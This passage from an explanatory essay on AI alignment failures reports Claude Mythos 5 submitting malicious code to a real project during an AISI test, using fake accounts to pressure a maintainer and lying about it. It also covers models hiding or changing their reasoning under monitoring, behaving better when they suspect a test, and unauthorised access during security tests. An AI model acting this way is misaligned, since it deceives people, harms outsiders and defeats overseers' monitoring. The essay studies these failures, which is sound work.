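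This was a small run that did not contribute to any model Google released, so undoing the mistake was easy. The same mistake in a larger run could be much harder to find if the developers relied mainly on the model's reasoning to judge whether training had gone well. They might even respond to the fall in suspicious words by strengthening the penalty. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes Google's policy for preventing this, which is to use what its monitors find to fix weaknesses in training tasks but avoid training models directly against the monitors.

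Written reasoning may become a less reliable guide even without such a mistake. OpenAI tested whether its models could change their written reasoning when told to, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases with reasoning of a certain length. Two earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 Thinking, succeeded in 16.1% and 1.7%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Astra also sometimes wrote much less when it knew its reasoning was being monitored. OpenAI did not conclude that Astra routinely deceives people, but the company is looking for other ways to monitor the model, such as examining activity inside its network.

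### A security test that reached real people

In July 2026, an AI model tried to attack a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI had asked the model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had given the model internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally limit its use for hacking, to measure the model's full abilities.

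After its first attempts at the task failed, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the real project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It also lied by calling this an innocent mistake, according to Semafor's *Anthropic, OpenAI models attempt to fool humans*. Under Anthropic's written principles, Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive".

The model was still trying to complete the task it had been given, which included hacking, but it gave too little weight to the limits of the test. When the permitted methods failed, it searched more widely and found one outside those limits, so stronger optimisation made a small mismatch worse. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

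A human reviewer rejected the malicious code. Shivam reports in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* that AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, three days after the tests began, and contained the incident within about an hour. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions across seven models, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI (2026) later investigated the incident and reported that it had caused no real-world harm, but still considered it serious.

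AISI and Anthropic then replayed parts of the test to find out why Mythos 5 had done this. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the original run, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. When AISI asked whether going ahead would cause harm, the model often said yes, but in its reasoning during the attack, it frequently treated real targets as part of the simulation.

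The model could tell that the attack was harmful when asked, but this had little effect on what it did, so better knowledge alone probably would not have stopped it. That is a bad sign for Campos's hope that an AI would act on what it found to be good.

AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models suspecting a test. If the models behaved better only because they suspected a test, their behaviour outside tests might not have improved.

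Newer models from OpenAI did worse in a similar AISI test, in which every target was simulated. Financial Express reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5 in a smaller set of runs. Attacks became much less common when the researchers told Astra that anything they had not listed was off limits. Astra seemed better behaved than Sol in ordinary programming, with about half as many serious warnings in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks. A model can evidently become safer in one kind of work while becoming more dangerous in another, so developers can't judge from any single trend whether its goals are getting closer to the intended ones.

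AISI no longer gives models internet access in these tests by default and has improved its monitoring. These measures make it harder for a model to reach real people, but they do not change what the model would do if it could. Rewriting the instructions, as the researchers did for Astra, has a similar weakness because people must anticipate which limits a model might ignore.

### How much the repairs tell us

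In all four cases, people found the problem and knew at least one way to reduce it. This supports Barak and others who expect AI to fail in visible ways that developers can learn from. The GPT-4o case supports them most directly, since OpenAI missed the fault before launch but corrected it within days, in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

But a list of known faults leaves out any that nobody has noticed, so it will make detection look more reliable than it is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fault the company almost missed. After learning that Claude models might have reached the internet during security tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records and found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search had left out some relevant records, so it missed a fourth case, from January 2026,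 which the company found in August while collecting records for an outside evaluator. A much wider search, of about 481 million records, found no others as serious.

The January case went unnoticed for about seven months, although the model apparently did nothing to hide it from Anthropic. Developers would probably take longer to find a fault that a model was trying to hide, and Google's training run shows that they could accidentally encourage hiding.

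None of these systems could stop people from fixing it. OpenAI could replace GPT-4o whenever it chose, and Twitter's algorithm could not stop anyone from rewriting it. Mythos 5 deceived a stranger to get its code accepted, but AISI still controlled the computers it ran on. Yudkowsky's argument that people get only one real try is about an AI that could defeat such control, and he expects that people could correct weaker ones.

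Successful repairs of current systems do little to settle the dispute between optimists and pessimists about superintelligence, because both sides expect most repairs to succeed. Suppose the optimist thinks developers will fix a fault in a current system 95% of the time, and the pessimist thinks 90%. Someone who considered the two equally likely to be right, then saw four independent faults repaired, should raise the probability that the optimist is right only from 50% to about 55%. Evidence from models that tried to resist correction would be more useful, especially if developers could learn how often they noticed such attempts and how often they stopped them.
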